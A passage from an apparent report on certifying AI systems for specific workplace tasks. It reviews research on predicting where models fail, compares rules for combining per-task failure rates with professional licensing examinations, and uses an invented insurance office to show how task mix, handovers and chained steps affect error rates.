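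Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight models by scoring how well people's expectations, as estimated from the survey, matched each model's answers. GPT-4 came first for users willing to rely on a model at 50% confidence but last for users who required 99%, scoring 0.379 against 0.392 for Alpaca, a much smaller model. That gap is tiny and rests on 500 sampled pairs of questions, so it could be chance. The similarity between the two scores is more worrying, because the 99% score depends almost entirely on the questions a model gets wrong. Both scores imply that people would have been a little over 60% confident in those answers, so they trusted the strongest model's mistakes about as much as the weakest model's.

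These models date from 2023 or earlier, and each participant saw only one answer before revising an estimate. A manager who has read hundreds of letters written by a system should predict its performance better than these participants did, at least on letters.

### Models that can define a concept but not use it

An examiner can usually tell whether a person understands a concept by asking a few well-chosen questions. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain that this works because people misunderstand a concept in only a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a single question can expose the mistake.

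The researchers define a keystone as a minimal set of questions that people can answer without error only if they interpret a concept correctly. A keystone is also a valid test of an AI model if the model misunderstands the concept only in ways that people do. A model that misunderstands it in some other way can pass the keystone and still get other questions about the concept wrong. The researchers call this Potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

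The main experiment tested whether models that could define a concept could also use it. Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, then tried to recognise examples, write their own and edit others. They gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. For concepts they had defined correctly, they still failed 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the editing tasks, and misjudged about 27.5% of the examples. (The paper reports this last rate as 0.55, on a scale where guessing scores 1.) GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't follow it, and then recognised that they didn't rhyme.

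When the researchers required several correct judgements about examples as well as a correct definition, success on further examples became only modestly more likely. This suggests that the problem is not only that a definition is too easy a test.

A more serious weakness is that they didn't give the same tasks to people. They assumed that a person who can define a concept can use it, and relied on examples of errors that such a person wouldn't make. Many teachers would disagree, having met students who can recite the definition of Pareto optimality but can't construct an example of it. The experiment is good evidence that these models' definitions poorly predicted their ability to use a concept, but weaker evidence that people are different.

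The models came out in 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones probably do better. Self-contradiction, one part of the problem, was already becoming less common. When the researchers asked models to produce an example and then judge it in a separate query, GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time and o3-mini about 1.5%.

Random sampling still works. As Mancoridis and colleagues point out, a model that gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions should get about 95% on another sample from the same exam. But a certifier shouldn't accept a system's explanation of the work as evidence that it can do the work. The insurer's system might correctly explain why the policy excludes gradual damage, then pay a claim for a ten-year-old stain.

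### Errors on easy cases

A certifier who tests only hard cases may miss failures on easy ones. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, studied 32 models released between 2020 and 2023 and found that it was unsafe to assume a model that handled hard questions could also do easy ones. They used five kinds of question: additions, anagrams, geography, science and text-handling jobs such as rearranging an agenda. They scored each question's difficulty from 0 to 100, using people's estimates of how likely an average person was to fail it, and tried 15 ways of phrasing the instructions for each kind.

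The models did worse on questions that people found harder, so human judgements of difficulty had some predictive value. But the models made errors at almost every level of difficulty, however low. The exception was GPT-4's science answers, which were almost perfect up to medium difficulty. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions. Later models declined fewer questions than early ones and gave more wrong answers instead. People who were asked to check the answers often accepted wrong ones, even on questions they considered easy.

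Those results are out of date, because none of the models used tools or reasoned at length before answering, as current models do. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later collected dozens of similar failures in newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but these anecdotes can't show how common the failures were. *Humanity's First Exam* is a better guide to current models, and its results suggest errors on easy questions have become much rarer but still happen.

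The two studies can both be right about whether human difficulty predicts AI errors, because they made different comparisons. The 2024 study compared questions of the same kind, and models did worse on the ones people found harder. *Humanity's First Exam* compared different kinds of question, and models tended to do better on the kinds that people did worse on. A claims handler may therefore be right about which of two burst-pipe claims the system is more likely to get wrong, but wrong to expect more errors in valuing a claim than in reading the receipts.

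Research from autumn 2026 suggests that human patterns carry over to AI in some areas but not others. In *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026), people who met an invented verb in active sentences readily used it in passive ones, even without knowing what it meant, while language models relied more on similarity of meaning. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2026) found that survey questions designed for people predicted how risky a model's written advice would be, but not how risky a person's would be. Choices between lotteries predicted neither. The study concerned attitudes to risk rather than competence, but it shows that a human test can sometimes work better on a model than on a person.

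### Predicting success from ability and demand

A capability profile replaces these intuitions with estimates of a system's level on several underlying abilities. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, compare it to knowing how high an athlete can jump. If her limit is two metres, we can predict that she will fail at three. Knowing that she cleared 85% of her attempts is much less useful, because that percentage depends on how high the bar was.

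To build a profile, raters first score each test item for how much of each ability it demands. A statistical model then infers the system's level on each ability from the items it passed and failed. To predict success on a new item, the certifier compares those levels with the item's demands. For an item that demands a single ability, Prunty and colleagues' formula is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + c − d))

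Here c is the system's level, d is the item's demand, and a is a constant that applies to every item. If a is zero, a system whose level equals the demand has a 50% chance of success. That chance rises to 73% if the system is one level above the demand and 88% if it is two levels above, and falls to 27% if it is one level below.

Suppose a claim requires level 2 in language and level 3 in planning, and the system has level 4 in language and level 2 in planning. Its margins are +2 and −1. The average margin would give a 62% chance of success, and the worse margin alone would give 27%. Prunty and colleagues use a rule between these two that gives the weaker ability more weight, which results in 41% here.

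The statistical model infers a system's ability levels by working backward from its test results. If a system passes long claims that need little planning but fails short ones that need a lot, planning is probably its weak point. This works only if the test includes items that demand a lot of one ability and little of the other. If every hard claim demands a lot of both, the results can't show which one the system lacked.

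### ADeLe's predictions on new tasks

The best evidence for this approach comes from ADeLe (annotated demand levels), a set of 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) presents 18 rubrics that rate a question's demands from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the question is and how long it takes. GPT-4o rated every question with these rubrics, and its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people on a sample.

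The researchers ran 15 models on the questions. A model's level on an ability is roughly the demand at which it succeeds half the time. One small DeepSeek model had levels of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. It scored 90.5% on a set of school mathematics problems that typically demand levels 2 and 1, and 13.3% on a set of olympiad problems with demands around 4 and 5. The two scores are consistent given these demands, though people could have cited the first to show that the model can "reason" and the second to show that it can't.

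The ratings also show that a benchmark's name is a poor guide to what it measures. Results on MedCalcBench, a test of medical calculation, depend heavily on whether a model can find the relevant details in a patient's notes. A certifier could therefore be wrong to take a high score as evidence of skill in arithmetic.

For their main predictions, the researchers trained a separate statistical predictor for each model instead of subtracting demands from levels. They trained it on the demand ratings of the questions the model had passed and failed, plus a rating of how easy each question was to guess. They measured its accuracy by AUROC, the probability that the predictor rates success as more likely on a question the model got right than on one it got wrong. A predictor that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5.

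On average, the predictor scored 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks it hadn't seen and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks. The researchers also trained a language model to predict success from the text of the question. It did equally well on familiar tasks but scored 0.79 on new ones. The demand ratings therefore seem to capture something a certifier needs, information that carries over between tasks.

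*ADeLe*, a summary by Microsoft, which took part in the study, says the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. This is probably too generous, because the figure matches GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks, and AUROC isn't the share of predictions that were correct. The study's preprint, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), reports an AUROC of 0.85 for GPT-4o on new tasks.

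The predictor's estimated success rates on new tasks were also fairly accurate, differing from the actual rates by 2.2 percentage points on average. That is good enough to tell a promising task from a hopeless one. But if the insurer's limit is a failure rate of 0.5%, the average error is more than four times the limit, so a certifier can't use such a prediction in place of the 600 test cases.

Predictions may also get worse as models improve. On new benchmarks, AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.11 for models that reason before answering, compared with 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. The preprint attributes this to gaps in the range of questions and a shortage of very hard ones, which leaves few failures to train the predictor on. If so, harder questions should help, but today's models are much stronger than any of the 15 in the study.

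### Six systems and 18 work activities

Prunty and colleagues applied a similar method to office and manual work. They started with their own list of 18 abilities and had two AI models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, rate items from 22 benchmarks on each ability. They dropped two abilities on which the raters disagreed too much, and merged the other 16 into eight dimensions because items often demanded several at once. They gave the final test of 19,535 items to six systems, three from Google and three from OpenAI.

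| Ability | Average level of the six systems | Share of items demanding it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory (general knowledge) | 5.6 | 99% |
| Social cognition | 4.1 | 42% |
| Language | 4.0 | 100% |
| Information integration and control | 3.7 | 100% |
| Episodic memory | 3.2 | 50% |
| Action planning and simulation | 2.0 | 94% |
| Instrumental reasoning | 1.2 | 92% |
| Object permanence (keeping track of unseen things) | 0.3 | 36% |

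Levels differed much more between abilities than between systems. The average levels of the strongest and weakest abilities were more than five levels apart, while the overall averages of the best and worst systems were about one level apart. The best system, Gemini 3.1 Pro, stood out mainly in planning, where it reached 4.25 and the next best reached 2.37. If all current systems have the same weak points, a deployer can't avoid them by changing supplier.

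Prunty and colleagues say that level 4 on one ability isn't necessarily as demanding as level 4 on another. Some of the apparent unevenness may therefore come from how they wrote the rubrics. Comparisons between systems on the same ability don't have this problem.

To find out what jobs require, the researchers surveyed employees in six broad fields, from warehousing to programming, and kept 410 responses. Each person chose the five activities most important to their job from a list of 18 that included checking, researching and building rapport. They then imagined building a robot helper for each activity and divided 100 points among the five abilities it would need most. A system's suitability for an activity is the average of its ability levels, weighted by these points.

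Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 activities, and the order of the other systems hardly changed from one activity to the next. For every activity, the employees gave most of their points to the same few abilities, chiefly planning, knowledge, memory and language. This weighting averages away most of the unevenness in the profiles. The scores can help a deployer choose a system, but they are much less useful for deciding which tasks to give it, which is the main question in per-task certification.

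The score is also only comparative. Employees rated how important each ability was, not how much of it the work demanded. If they divide their points the same way for confirming a change of address and for rejecting a disputed claim, the system gets the same score for both. Prunty and colleagues say that the score isn't a probability of success, and they recommend using it to choose what to pilot.

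Their check on the method was also limited. They simulated test results for 20 agents with known abilities, then tried to recover the abilities from those results. The correlation between the true and recovered levels ranged from 0.76 to 0.92, depending on the ability. But they used the same equations to generate and analyse the results, so this check can't show whether real systems follow those equations. They also profiled models without the tools and other software that a deployer would add. In the certified configuration, these additions might make up for a weak ability, for example by keeping a list of documents that haven't arrived yet.

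### When a weaker system is more useful

Prunty and colleagues argue that a less capable system with systematic failures is "substantially more deployable" than a more accurate one whose failures are unpredictable. They don't test this claim, and in their results the strongest system is the most suitable for everything.

A weaker system could be more useful than a stronger one if people can predict where it will fail. Suppose a weaker system fails on 10% of an insurer's claims, all of them among the 15% that contain handwriting. People can take the handwritten claims, and the system can do the other 85% without a failure. A stronger system fails on only 2% of claims, but nobody can tell which. If the insurer allows a failure rate of 0.5%, it can use the weaker system for most of its claims but can't use the stronger one unless somebody checks everything. If it allows 3%, the stronger system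 can do all the work.

Where there is no fixed limit, the choice depends on costs. In every hundred claims, the weaker system leaves 15 for people to handle, and the stronger one makes two mistakes. If people make no mistakes, the stronger system is cheaper as long as a mistake costs less than 7.5 times as much as having a person handle a claim. That might be true of a clumsy letter, but probably not of a wrongly rejected claim.

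ADeLe's figures allow a rough test of whether predictability can make up for lower accuracy in real models. GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly and OpenAI's o1 answered 84%, but GPT-4o's failures were slightly easier to predict, with an AUROC of 0.88 against 0.85. Suppose people handled the 30% of questions that the predictor rated riskiest for each model. If the risk scores follow normal distributions, GPT-4o would fail on about 12% of the remaining questions and o1 on about 5.5%. GPT-4o's small advantage in predictability is far from enough to make up for its lower accuracy.

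So the claim holds for some possible pairs of systems, but neither study shows that it holds for a real pair. To compare two systems, a deployer can work out what share of cases each system could handle within the failure limit after people take the cases that look risky. The more accurate system will often, but not always, handle the larger share.

### Checking predictions against real work

ADeLe's tests on unseen benchmarks are a serious check, but benchmark questions come with all the necessary information and a known answer. Prunty and colleagues accept that their approach still needs to be compared with how systems perform in actual use. They also suggest rating workplace tasks with the same rubrics as the test items, so that demands and abilities are on one scale. They didn't do this themselves because no suitable collection of tasks exists for most jobs, though a deployer with a log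 of past cases already has one.

An AI model could rate the 500 or so claims that the insurer sampled to estimate task shares, and experienced handlers could check some of the ratings. The insurer would then hold back several whole tasks, fit the profile to results from the others, and write down a predicted failure rate for each held-back task before running the certified configuration on it. Holding back random claims from every task would be too easy a test, since ordinary sampling already supports predictions about those claims.

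The profile should also have to predict performance better than methods that take less work, such as assuming that the system's average failure rate applies to every task, asking handlers which tasks the system will do badly, or trying 20 cases of each task. If those 20 cases predict the next 200 better than the profile does, there is little reason to build a profile. The certifier should examine most closely the tasks that the profile rated as safe but the system did badly.

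Suppose the profile predicts that the system will fail on 1% of typed burst-pipe claims and 30% of disputed valuations. Fifty cases of each would be enough to check whether the system fails more often on disputed valuations. But it would take about 300 burst-pipe claims without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 1%. For tasks with strict limits on failure, checking the prediction takes as many cases as certifying the task directly.

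Until somebody runs such trials, profiles are most useful for deciding what to test first and for noticing cases unlike those the certifier tested. If none of the tested claims demanded planning above level 3, the test results don't cover a claim rated 5, even if it is submitted on the usual form. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses ADeLe's ratings to estimate the risk of failure before a model answers, while the case can still be given to a person.

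## Combining task results into one decision

After testing a system on ten tasks, a certifier has ten failure rates and must combine them into one decision about the role. The rule for combining them can affect that decision as much as the rates do. In practice the certifier should use the upper bounds on the rates that its tests support, but the rules are easier to compare in the invented ten-task role, where the true rates are known.

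A compensatory rule lets strength on one task offset weakness on another. It usually averages the success rates, weighted by each task's share of cases, and compares the result with a pass mark. In the invented role, the system fails 0.5% of the time on nine tasks and 20% of the time on the tenth, which makes up 4% of cases. Its average success rate is 98.72%, so it passes a 98% mark. It would still pass if it failed 38% of the tenth task's cases.

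Under an all-must-pass rule, a system that fails any required task fails overall. The CRAB-H draft uses this rule for its robot's five abilities. If the limit in the invented role is a 2% failure rate on each task, the certifier has to reject the system for the whole role because it fails the tenth task. Rejection could be the worst available outcome. If the staff fail on 2% of every kind of case, the office will make more mistakes without the system (2%) than if the system handled every case (1.28%).

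A mixed rule sets a minimum score for each critical task and a minimum average for the rest. The system passes the 98% mark if the weak task isn't critical and fails if it is, so the certifier should decide which tasks are critical before seeing any results.

The fourth rule adds up the expected harm:

expected harm = sum over tasks of (task share × failure rate × severity)

In 1,000 cases, the system makes 4.8 mistakes on the nine good tasks and 8 on the weak one. If an ordinary mistake counts as 1 and a weak-task mistake as 10, the total harm is 84.8, nearly all of it from the weak task. If a weak-task mistake counts as only 0.1, the total is 5.6, and the weak task contributes just 0.8. If the system also sends a customer's papers to a stranger once in 10,000 cases, and the certifier counts each such mistake as 1,000, the harm per 1,000 cases rises by 100. That is more than all the other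 mistakes combined, though the success rate falls by only 0.01 percentage points.

Expected harm is the most informative of the four rules, but it lets a reduction in one kind of mistake offset an increase in another. On these figures, a deployer that eliminated all the smaller mistakes could let misdirected papers increase by 85% without raising the total expected harm. The severity scores also depend on judgement. The worst failures therefore need a separate limit that no improvement elsewhere can offset, as they have in aviation.

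### From the average to the weakest link

A single formula, the weighted power mean, covers both the compensatory average and the all-must-pass rule. For tasks with success rates x and shares w, it is:

M = (sum of w × xᵖ)^(1/p)

At p = 1 this is the ordinary weighted average. As p falls, low scores count for more, and in the limit only the lowest score counts. (At p = 0 the formula doesn't work as written, but its limit is the geometric mean.) The invented role gives these results:

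| p | Combined success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 (weighted average) | 98.7% |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 98.6% |
| −5 | just under 98% |
| −10 | 96.8% |
| −50 | 85.3% |
| −∞ (weakest task) | 80% |

The same test results pass a 98% mark at p = 0 and fail it at p = −5. A certifier would find it hard to explain to a deployer why −5 was the right number. The effect of p also depends on whether the certifier puts success rates or failure rates into the formula. With failure rates, p = 1 gives 1.28% and p = 2 gives 4%.

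Prunty and colleagues use a power mean to combine a system's ability levels into a suitability score. They set its exponent, p, to 0 and describe the choice as a policy assumption that the data can't settle. When they varied p, on average nearly 12 of the 15 pairwise orderings of their six systems stayed the same, and Gemini 3.1 Pro remained first for 17 of 18 work activities. The choice of p therefore matters little when a deployer is ranking systems and one is better at almost everything, but it matters much more when a certifier has to pass or fail a system with one serious weakness. For that decision, explicit minimums are easier to defend than a value of p.

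### How professional examinations choose

Examiners use both of the simpler rules. Under the US Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), a pilot who fails any area of operation fails the practical test. In an ophthalmology board's oral examination, a strong performance in one content area can make up for a poor one in another, according to the help page *scoring model*. The difference makes some sense, since a pilot who can't land the plane usually can't hand the task to a colleague.

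Requiring candidates to pass every task can be very harsh. *Development and validation of a simulation-based assessment of operative competence* describes a test in which 13 trainee surgeons performed eight simulated procedures. Nine passed on their total score, including all seven senior trainees. Only one trainee passed every procedure, so that requirement would have failed at least six of the seven seniors.

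Requiring candidates to pass more parts makes unfit candidates less likely to pass and fit ones more likely to fail. Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger (2015) estimated both effects in *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components*, using the results of 147 medical students in Heidelberg who had to pass two written examinations and a practical one. Their statistical model implied that each examination alone would pass about a third of the students who were unqualified in its subject. Requiring all three lowered the share of unqualified students who passed to about 17%, but it also failed 3.5% of the qualified students, compared with at most 2% for any single examination. Because so few students were unqualified, they made up only 36% of those who failed.

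Heidelberg let students retake each examination twice. If unqualified students learned nothing between attempts, more than half of them would eventually pass all three examinations.

Japan's primary care board also requires candidates to pass every part of its examination. Onishi and colleagues (2018), in *Combining Scores Based on Compensatory and Noncompensatory Scoring Rules*, analysed 251 candidates' results on four parts: a clinical encounter, communication with patients, multiple-choice questions and a portfolio. Reliability was 0.33 when candidates had to pass all four parts and 0.86 when one combined score decided. The gap is probably exaggerated, because the first figure measures agreement between pass/fail decisions and the second measures the reliability of a score. Still, a combined score draws on more evidence than any one part, and chance errors in the parts tend to cancel out.

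A reliable score can still hide a serious weakness. Communication scores in the Japanese examination had a correlation of only about 0.1 with the multiple-choice and portfolio scores, so a candidate's medical knowledge did little to predict how well they talked to patients. *Investigating assessment standards and fixed passing marks in dental undergraduate finals* (2025) notes that healthcare educators often believe strongly that students should have to pass each paper, even though compensatory scoring tends to be more reliable. Their view is reasonable when skills are this weakly related, and an AI system's skills may be too.

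Wrong failures add up quickly for AI systems as well. With a limit of 0.5% per task, a system with a true failure rate of 0.1% passes the 1,550-case test that allows three failures about 93% of the time. But a rule that requires passing all ten such tests would reject it more than half the time, even though its failure rate is a fifth of the limit. Under per-task certification, the same system would lose an average of 0.7 of its ten tasks. This is one of the strongest practical arguments for per-task certification, because the certifier can be strict about every task without rejecting the whole system over one unlucky result.

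Some examiners use the mixed rule. Buckendahl and Davis-Becker (2012), in *Evaluating the Appropriateness and Use of Domain Critical Errors*, describe a clinical examination for American dentists in which three examiners score each procedure independently. A mistake counts only if at least two of them saw it. Most mistakes lower the total score, but a few, such as preparing the wrong tooth, fail the candidate immediately. *Use of Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE)* describes a similar rule for health workers in Nigeria learning to provide hormonal IUDs, who had to get every critical step right and at least 80% of the others.

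Buckendahl and Davis-Becker say that licensing authorities often accept failing more competent candidates to avoid passing incompetent ones, because their job is to protect the public. But they call it "perilous" to decide a candidate's result on very few items, and want programmes to use a job analysis to show that the skills they treat as critical are critical. They also cite a 1987 study of an internal medicine examination, which found that candidates who chose dangerous answers also did badly on other parts. When that is the case, a total score already catches many of the dangerous candidates. An AI system with uneven competence may choose dangerous answers and still do well on other parts, so separate minimum scores are more useful for AI than for people.

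### The same system in a different office

A weighted average is valid only for the mix of cases used to set the weights. In *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) models an organisation that chooses a system by its benchmark score but whose mix of work differs from the benchmark's. He concludes that losses in use exceed losses on the benchmark exactly when the tasks the organisation most often uses the system for are those the system handles worst.

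To see why, let w be each task's share of the office's cases, b its share of the benchmark and f the system's failure rate on it. The office's failure rate is the sum of w × f, and the benchmark's is the sum of b × f. Subtracting one from the other gives:

office rate − benchmark rate = sum of (w − b) × f

Both sets of shares add up to 1, so the differences w − b add up to zero. The result is positive if, on balance, the system does badly on the tasks that are more common in the office than on the benchmark. "Most" therefore has to mean most compared with the benchmark. A task the system does badly can be rare in the office and still make the benchmark score too high, if it is even rarer on the benchmark.

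If a benchmark gives the ten invented tasks equal weight, the system fails on 2.45% of it. The weak task makes up 4% of the original office's cases, 6 percentage points less than its 10% share of the benchmark. The system fails on that task 19.5 percentage points more often than on the others, so the office's failure rate is 0.06 × 19.5, or 1.17 points, lower than the benchmark's, which gives the same 1.28% as before. In a second office that uses the same system, but where the weak task makes up 30% of the cases, the failure rate is 3.9 points higher than the benchmark's, at 6.35%.

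The mix of tasks also determines which improvements are worth making. Halving the failure rate on the weak task would cut the overall failure rate by 1 percentage point on the benchmark, 0.4 points in the first office and 3 points in the second. Gans recommends that providers report performance by task category so that each organisation can apply its own weights.

This is a serious problem for whole-role certification. If the weak task grew from 4% to 8% of the first office's cases, the system would no longer meet the 98% mark, even though the system itself had not changed. A certificate for a single task isn't affected by such a shift, but it can still become unreliable if the mix of cases within the task changes.

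### The invented role, whole and by task

Under per-task certification, the system handles the nine tasks it does well and people handle the tenth. If people fail on 2% of the tenth task's cases, the office's failure rate is 0.96 × 0.5% + 0.04 × 2% = 0.56%, less than half the 1.28% under whole-role certification.

That assumes every weak-task case reaches a person. Let m be the fraction of weak-task cases that still reach the AI because nobody recognised them. Those cases fail 20% of the time instead of 2%, so the office's failure rate becomes 0.56% + 0.72% × m. If half of the weak-task cases reach the AI, the rate is 0.92%. If all of them do, it is back to 1.28%.

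Handing cases over can cause mistakes of its own. A person may miss a note that the system made, or assume that the system has already checked the customer's identity. Let h be the extra fraction of handed-over cases that fail for such reasons. Sorting also goes wrong in the other direction. Let f now be the fraction of the other nine tasks' cases that somebody sends to people by mistake, and assume that people fail on 2% of those too. The full failure rate, in per cent, is:

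0.56 + 0.72m + 4(1 − m)h + 96f(0.015 + h)

The table shows how these problems add up. Each of the last three rows adds one problem to the row above.

| Arrangement | Failures per 10,000 cases |
|---|---|
| People do everything, failing 2% of the time | 200 |
| The system does everything | 128 |
| People do the weak task, with perfect sorting | 56 |
| A fifth of weak-task cases still reach the system | 70 |
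| Handover spoils 2% of the cases passed to people | 77 |
| 5% of the other cases also go to people | 94 |

Per-task certification is fairly robust to leaks and handover mistakes. If only weak-task cases are handed over, it makes fewer mistakes than whole-role certification as long as handover spoils less than 18% of them, however many other weak-task cases reach the system. With the leaks and handover mistakes in the table, false alarms cancel this advantage once about 15% of the cases from tasks the system does well go to people. People then handle almost 18% of all the work, although the weak task makes up only 4% of it.

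The margin is much smaller if dividing the work also spoils cases that the system keeps, perhaps because staff and the system update the same file. Per-task certification then loses its advantage if the division spoils 0.72% of all cases, even with perfect sorting.

Giving weak-task cases to a person can stop saving money before that point. It prevents a failure 18% of the time, so it saves money only if a failure costs more than about 5.6 times as much as having a person handle the case. The deployer also has to pay for sorting the cases.

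### When one case needs several tasks

In the invented role, each case belongs to one task, but many real cases involve several. To settle a claim, the insurer's system may have to read the photographs, check the policy, value the damage and write the letter, and a mistake at any point can spoil the result. If every case in the invented role had to go through all ten tasks, and failures were independent, the same test results would mean a failure rate of 1 − 0.995⁹ × 0.8, or 23.5%, instead of 1.28%. Giving the weak step to people would reduce the rate to 6.3%.

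A system can perform well on each of ten steps and still perform poorly on the whole task. If each step fails 0.5% of the time and the failures are independent, 4.9% of cases will fail at one or more steps. The rate would be only 0.5% if the same cases failed at every step, and 5% if no case failed at more than one. Evaluators can't tell from separate tests of the ten steps which of these figures is closest to the true rate.

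In what economists call O-ring production, the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one badly done task lowers the value of the rest. The term comes from a 1993 paper by Michael Kremer and refers to the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, by aleximas, gives the example of a drummer who is mostly on the beat. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models a job of this kind, in which a worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and does them better. Whether it pays to automate one task therefore depends on which others are automated, and sometimes automation pays only if several tasks are automated at once.

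If that is right, people's 2% failure rate on the weak task might fall once they have nothing else to do, though in practice they could also get worse at spotting problems in claims they see only part of. Gans and Goldfarb also argue that bottlenecks matter more than how far AI can do a job's tasks on average. In the ten-step case, improving the weak step from 80% to 98% raises the share of correct results by more than a fifth, while perfecting one of the good steps raises it by half a per cent.

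Checking work between steps catches errors but takes time. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, study when a firm should let AI do several steps in a row, which they call a chain, and have a worker check only the final output. In their model the chain succeeds only if every step does, and the worker has it run again until it succeeds. Three steps in one of their examples have these costs, in units of the worker's time:

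| Step | Cost if a person does it | Cost of checking one AI attempt | AI success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% |

Taken separately, the first two steps are cheaper for a person to do and the third is cheaper for AI, and dividing the work this way costs 35.4. The cheapest arrangement gives all three steps to AI, even though it fails at one of them 70% of the time. The whole chain then succeeds only about 26% of the time, so it needs nearly four attempts on average, but each attempt costs only 4 to check, for a total of 15.6.

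The position of a step can also matter. In another of their examples, AI is fairly good at two of four steps. Having AI do both with a single check is worthwhile if they are next to each other, but if a hard step separates them, it isn't worth using AI at all. Similarly, in real workflows, AI is more likely to do a step if it also does the neighbouring ones. For most occupations, however, Demirer and colleagues had to get the order of the steps from a language model.

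A certifier should be wary of these results, because they are based only on workers' time and on the assumption that the final check catches every failure. If the check on the three-step chain misses 5% of bad results, about 13% of the results the worker accepts will be wrong, because the chain produces about three bad results for every good one. At the same miss rate, the figure is about 0.6% if people do the first two steps correctly and AI does only the third. To keep wrong results below 0.5% of those accepted with the full chain, the check could miss no more than about 1 bad result in 580.

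The model shows a drawback of per-task certification that is hard to see when tasks are listed separately. Removing the system from one step in the middle of a chain splits the chain in two, which adds a check and two handovers. If someone can tell before the chain begins that a case will need the weak step, it is often better to send the whole case to a person at the start.

### Certifying a connected block

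The best argument for certifying several connected tasks as a block is that the office cares about the finished result, and testing the block measures that directly. By the 3/n rule, 600 complete claims without a failure show that the block fails less than 0.5% of the time. If its ten steps are certified separately, each with a failure limit of 0.5%, the certificates guarantee only that the block fails no more than about 5% of the time. To guarantee 0.5% for the whole block this way, each step would need a limit of 0.05%, which takes about 6,000 clean cases per step.

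The certifier could reach the same 0.5% limit by combining clean results from 600 tests of each step, but only by assuming that failures are independent and that each step receives the same kind of input at work as in its test. The second assumption is often wrong, because at work each step receives the previous step's output, including any errors or omissions. A test of the whole block includes these problems, as well as cases where a later step corrects an earlier mistake.

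Connected tasks aren't always worth certifying as a block. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) distinguishes jobs whose tasks an employer can easily separate from jobs whose tasks can't be reassigned independently. A summary from Princeton mentions three things that can hold tasks together: actions that must be synchronised, knowledge from one task that helps with another, and results that can only be measured jointly. The last is the clearest reason to certify tasks as a block. If nobody can tell whether a step was done well until the whole case is finished, a certifier has no evidence for certifying that step alone.

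Like a whole role's average, a block's average can hide a weakness if the block covers different kinds of case. The insurer could therefore certify the block from reading the photographs to writing the settlement letter only for ordinary burst-pipe claims, and have people handle disputed valuations from the start. Changes of address share no steps with these claims, so they can have their own certificate.

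## Keeping the system within its approved tasks

If the insurer certifies its system for ordinary burst-pipe claims but not for disputed valuations, someone or something has to tell the two apart when a claim arrives. If nobody recognises an excluded claim, it goes to the system anyway, and in the invented role the system would fail on 20% of such claims. The insurer can try to stop these claims with fixed input rules or a separate classifier. It can also rely on the system to refuse or escalate them, or have a person supervise.

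### What it is worth to see the boundary

Gans compares two users of the same AI model. The blind user knows only the model's average quality and has to use it for every task or none. The calibrated user can see how reliable the model is on each task before deciding whether to use it. Using the model on a task is worth 1 − e/q to either user, where e is the expected squared error on that task and q is the largest value of e at which the answer is still worth having. Doing without AI is worth 0.

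The blind user should adopt the model only if its average error is no more than q. The calibrated user relies on it only where e is below q, so no task lowers the total, and even a few reliable areas make the model worth having. On Gans's bridge, the span underfoot averages 6.8 metres, so someone who can accept at most 6 metres should stay off unless they can see the pylons and use only the short spans.

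Gans also gives a formula for when the model's knowledge is scattered at random. If the average error equals q, the blind user gains nothing and the calibrated user gains about 0.34 per task. If the average error is twice q, the blind user would lose 1 per task, but the calibrated user still gains about 0.18. A real deployer will gain less, because Gans's calibrated user sees the expected error perfectly and without spending any resources. As the deployer's estimate of the error gets noisier, its gain falls toward the blind user's.

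### Rules that check the input

With a fixed rule, ordinary software checks something measurable about a case before the AI system receives it. The insurer could send handlers every claim above £5,000, every claim with a handwritten attachment, and every claim on a type of policy that the certifier didn't test. Utah's prescribing pilots also use written escalation rules. Rules are cheap and easy to test, but they need data that somebody has recorded correctly, and they cover only the situations their author thought of. A rule based on value or policy type would miss a claim that turns into a dispute in the customer's third email.

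Engineers write boundaries of this kind for self-driving vehicles. A vehicle's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its automated driving system is designed to work, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. The vehicle can check its position against a map and measure its speed and the rainfall. Before it leaves the domain, it has to warn a driver and hand over control, or stop somewhere safe. The domain keeps the vehicle out of conditions that its designers know it can't handle, but difficult situations can still arise inside it, such as a mattress falling off a lorry on a dry road in daylight.

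A medical example is IDx-DR, an eye test that the US Food and Drug Administration cleared in April 2018. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and gives a result without a doctor interpreting the photographs. It is meant for adults with diabetes who have not been diagnosed with retinopathy, and not for patients who are pregnant or have had eye surgery. The software checks the quality of the photographs, and if it is too poor, gives no result. The staff then have to take new photographs or refer the patient. In the trial behind the clearance, the software could give a result for about 96% of patients.

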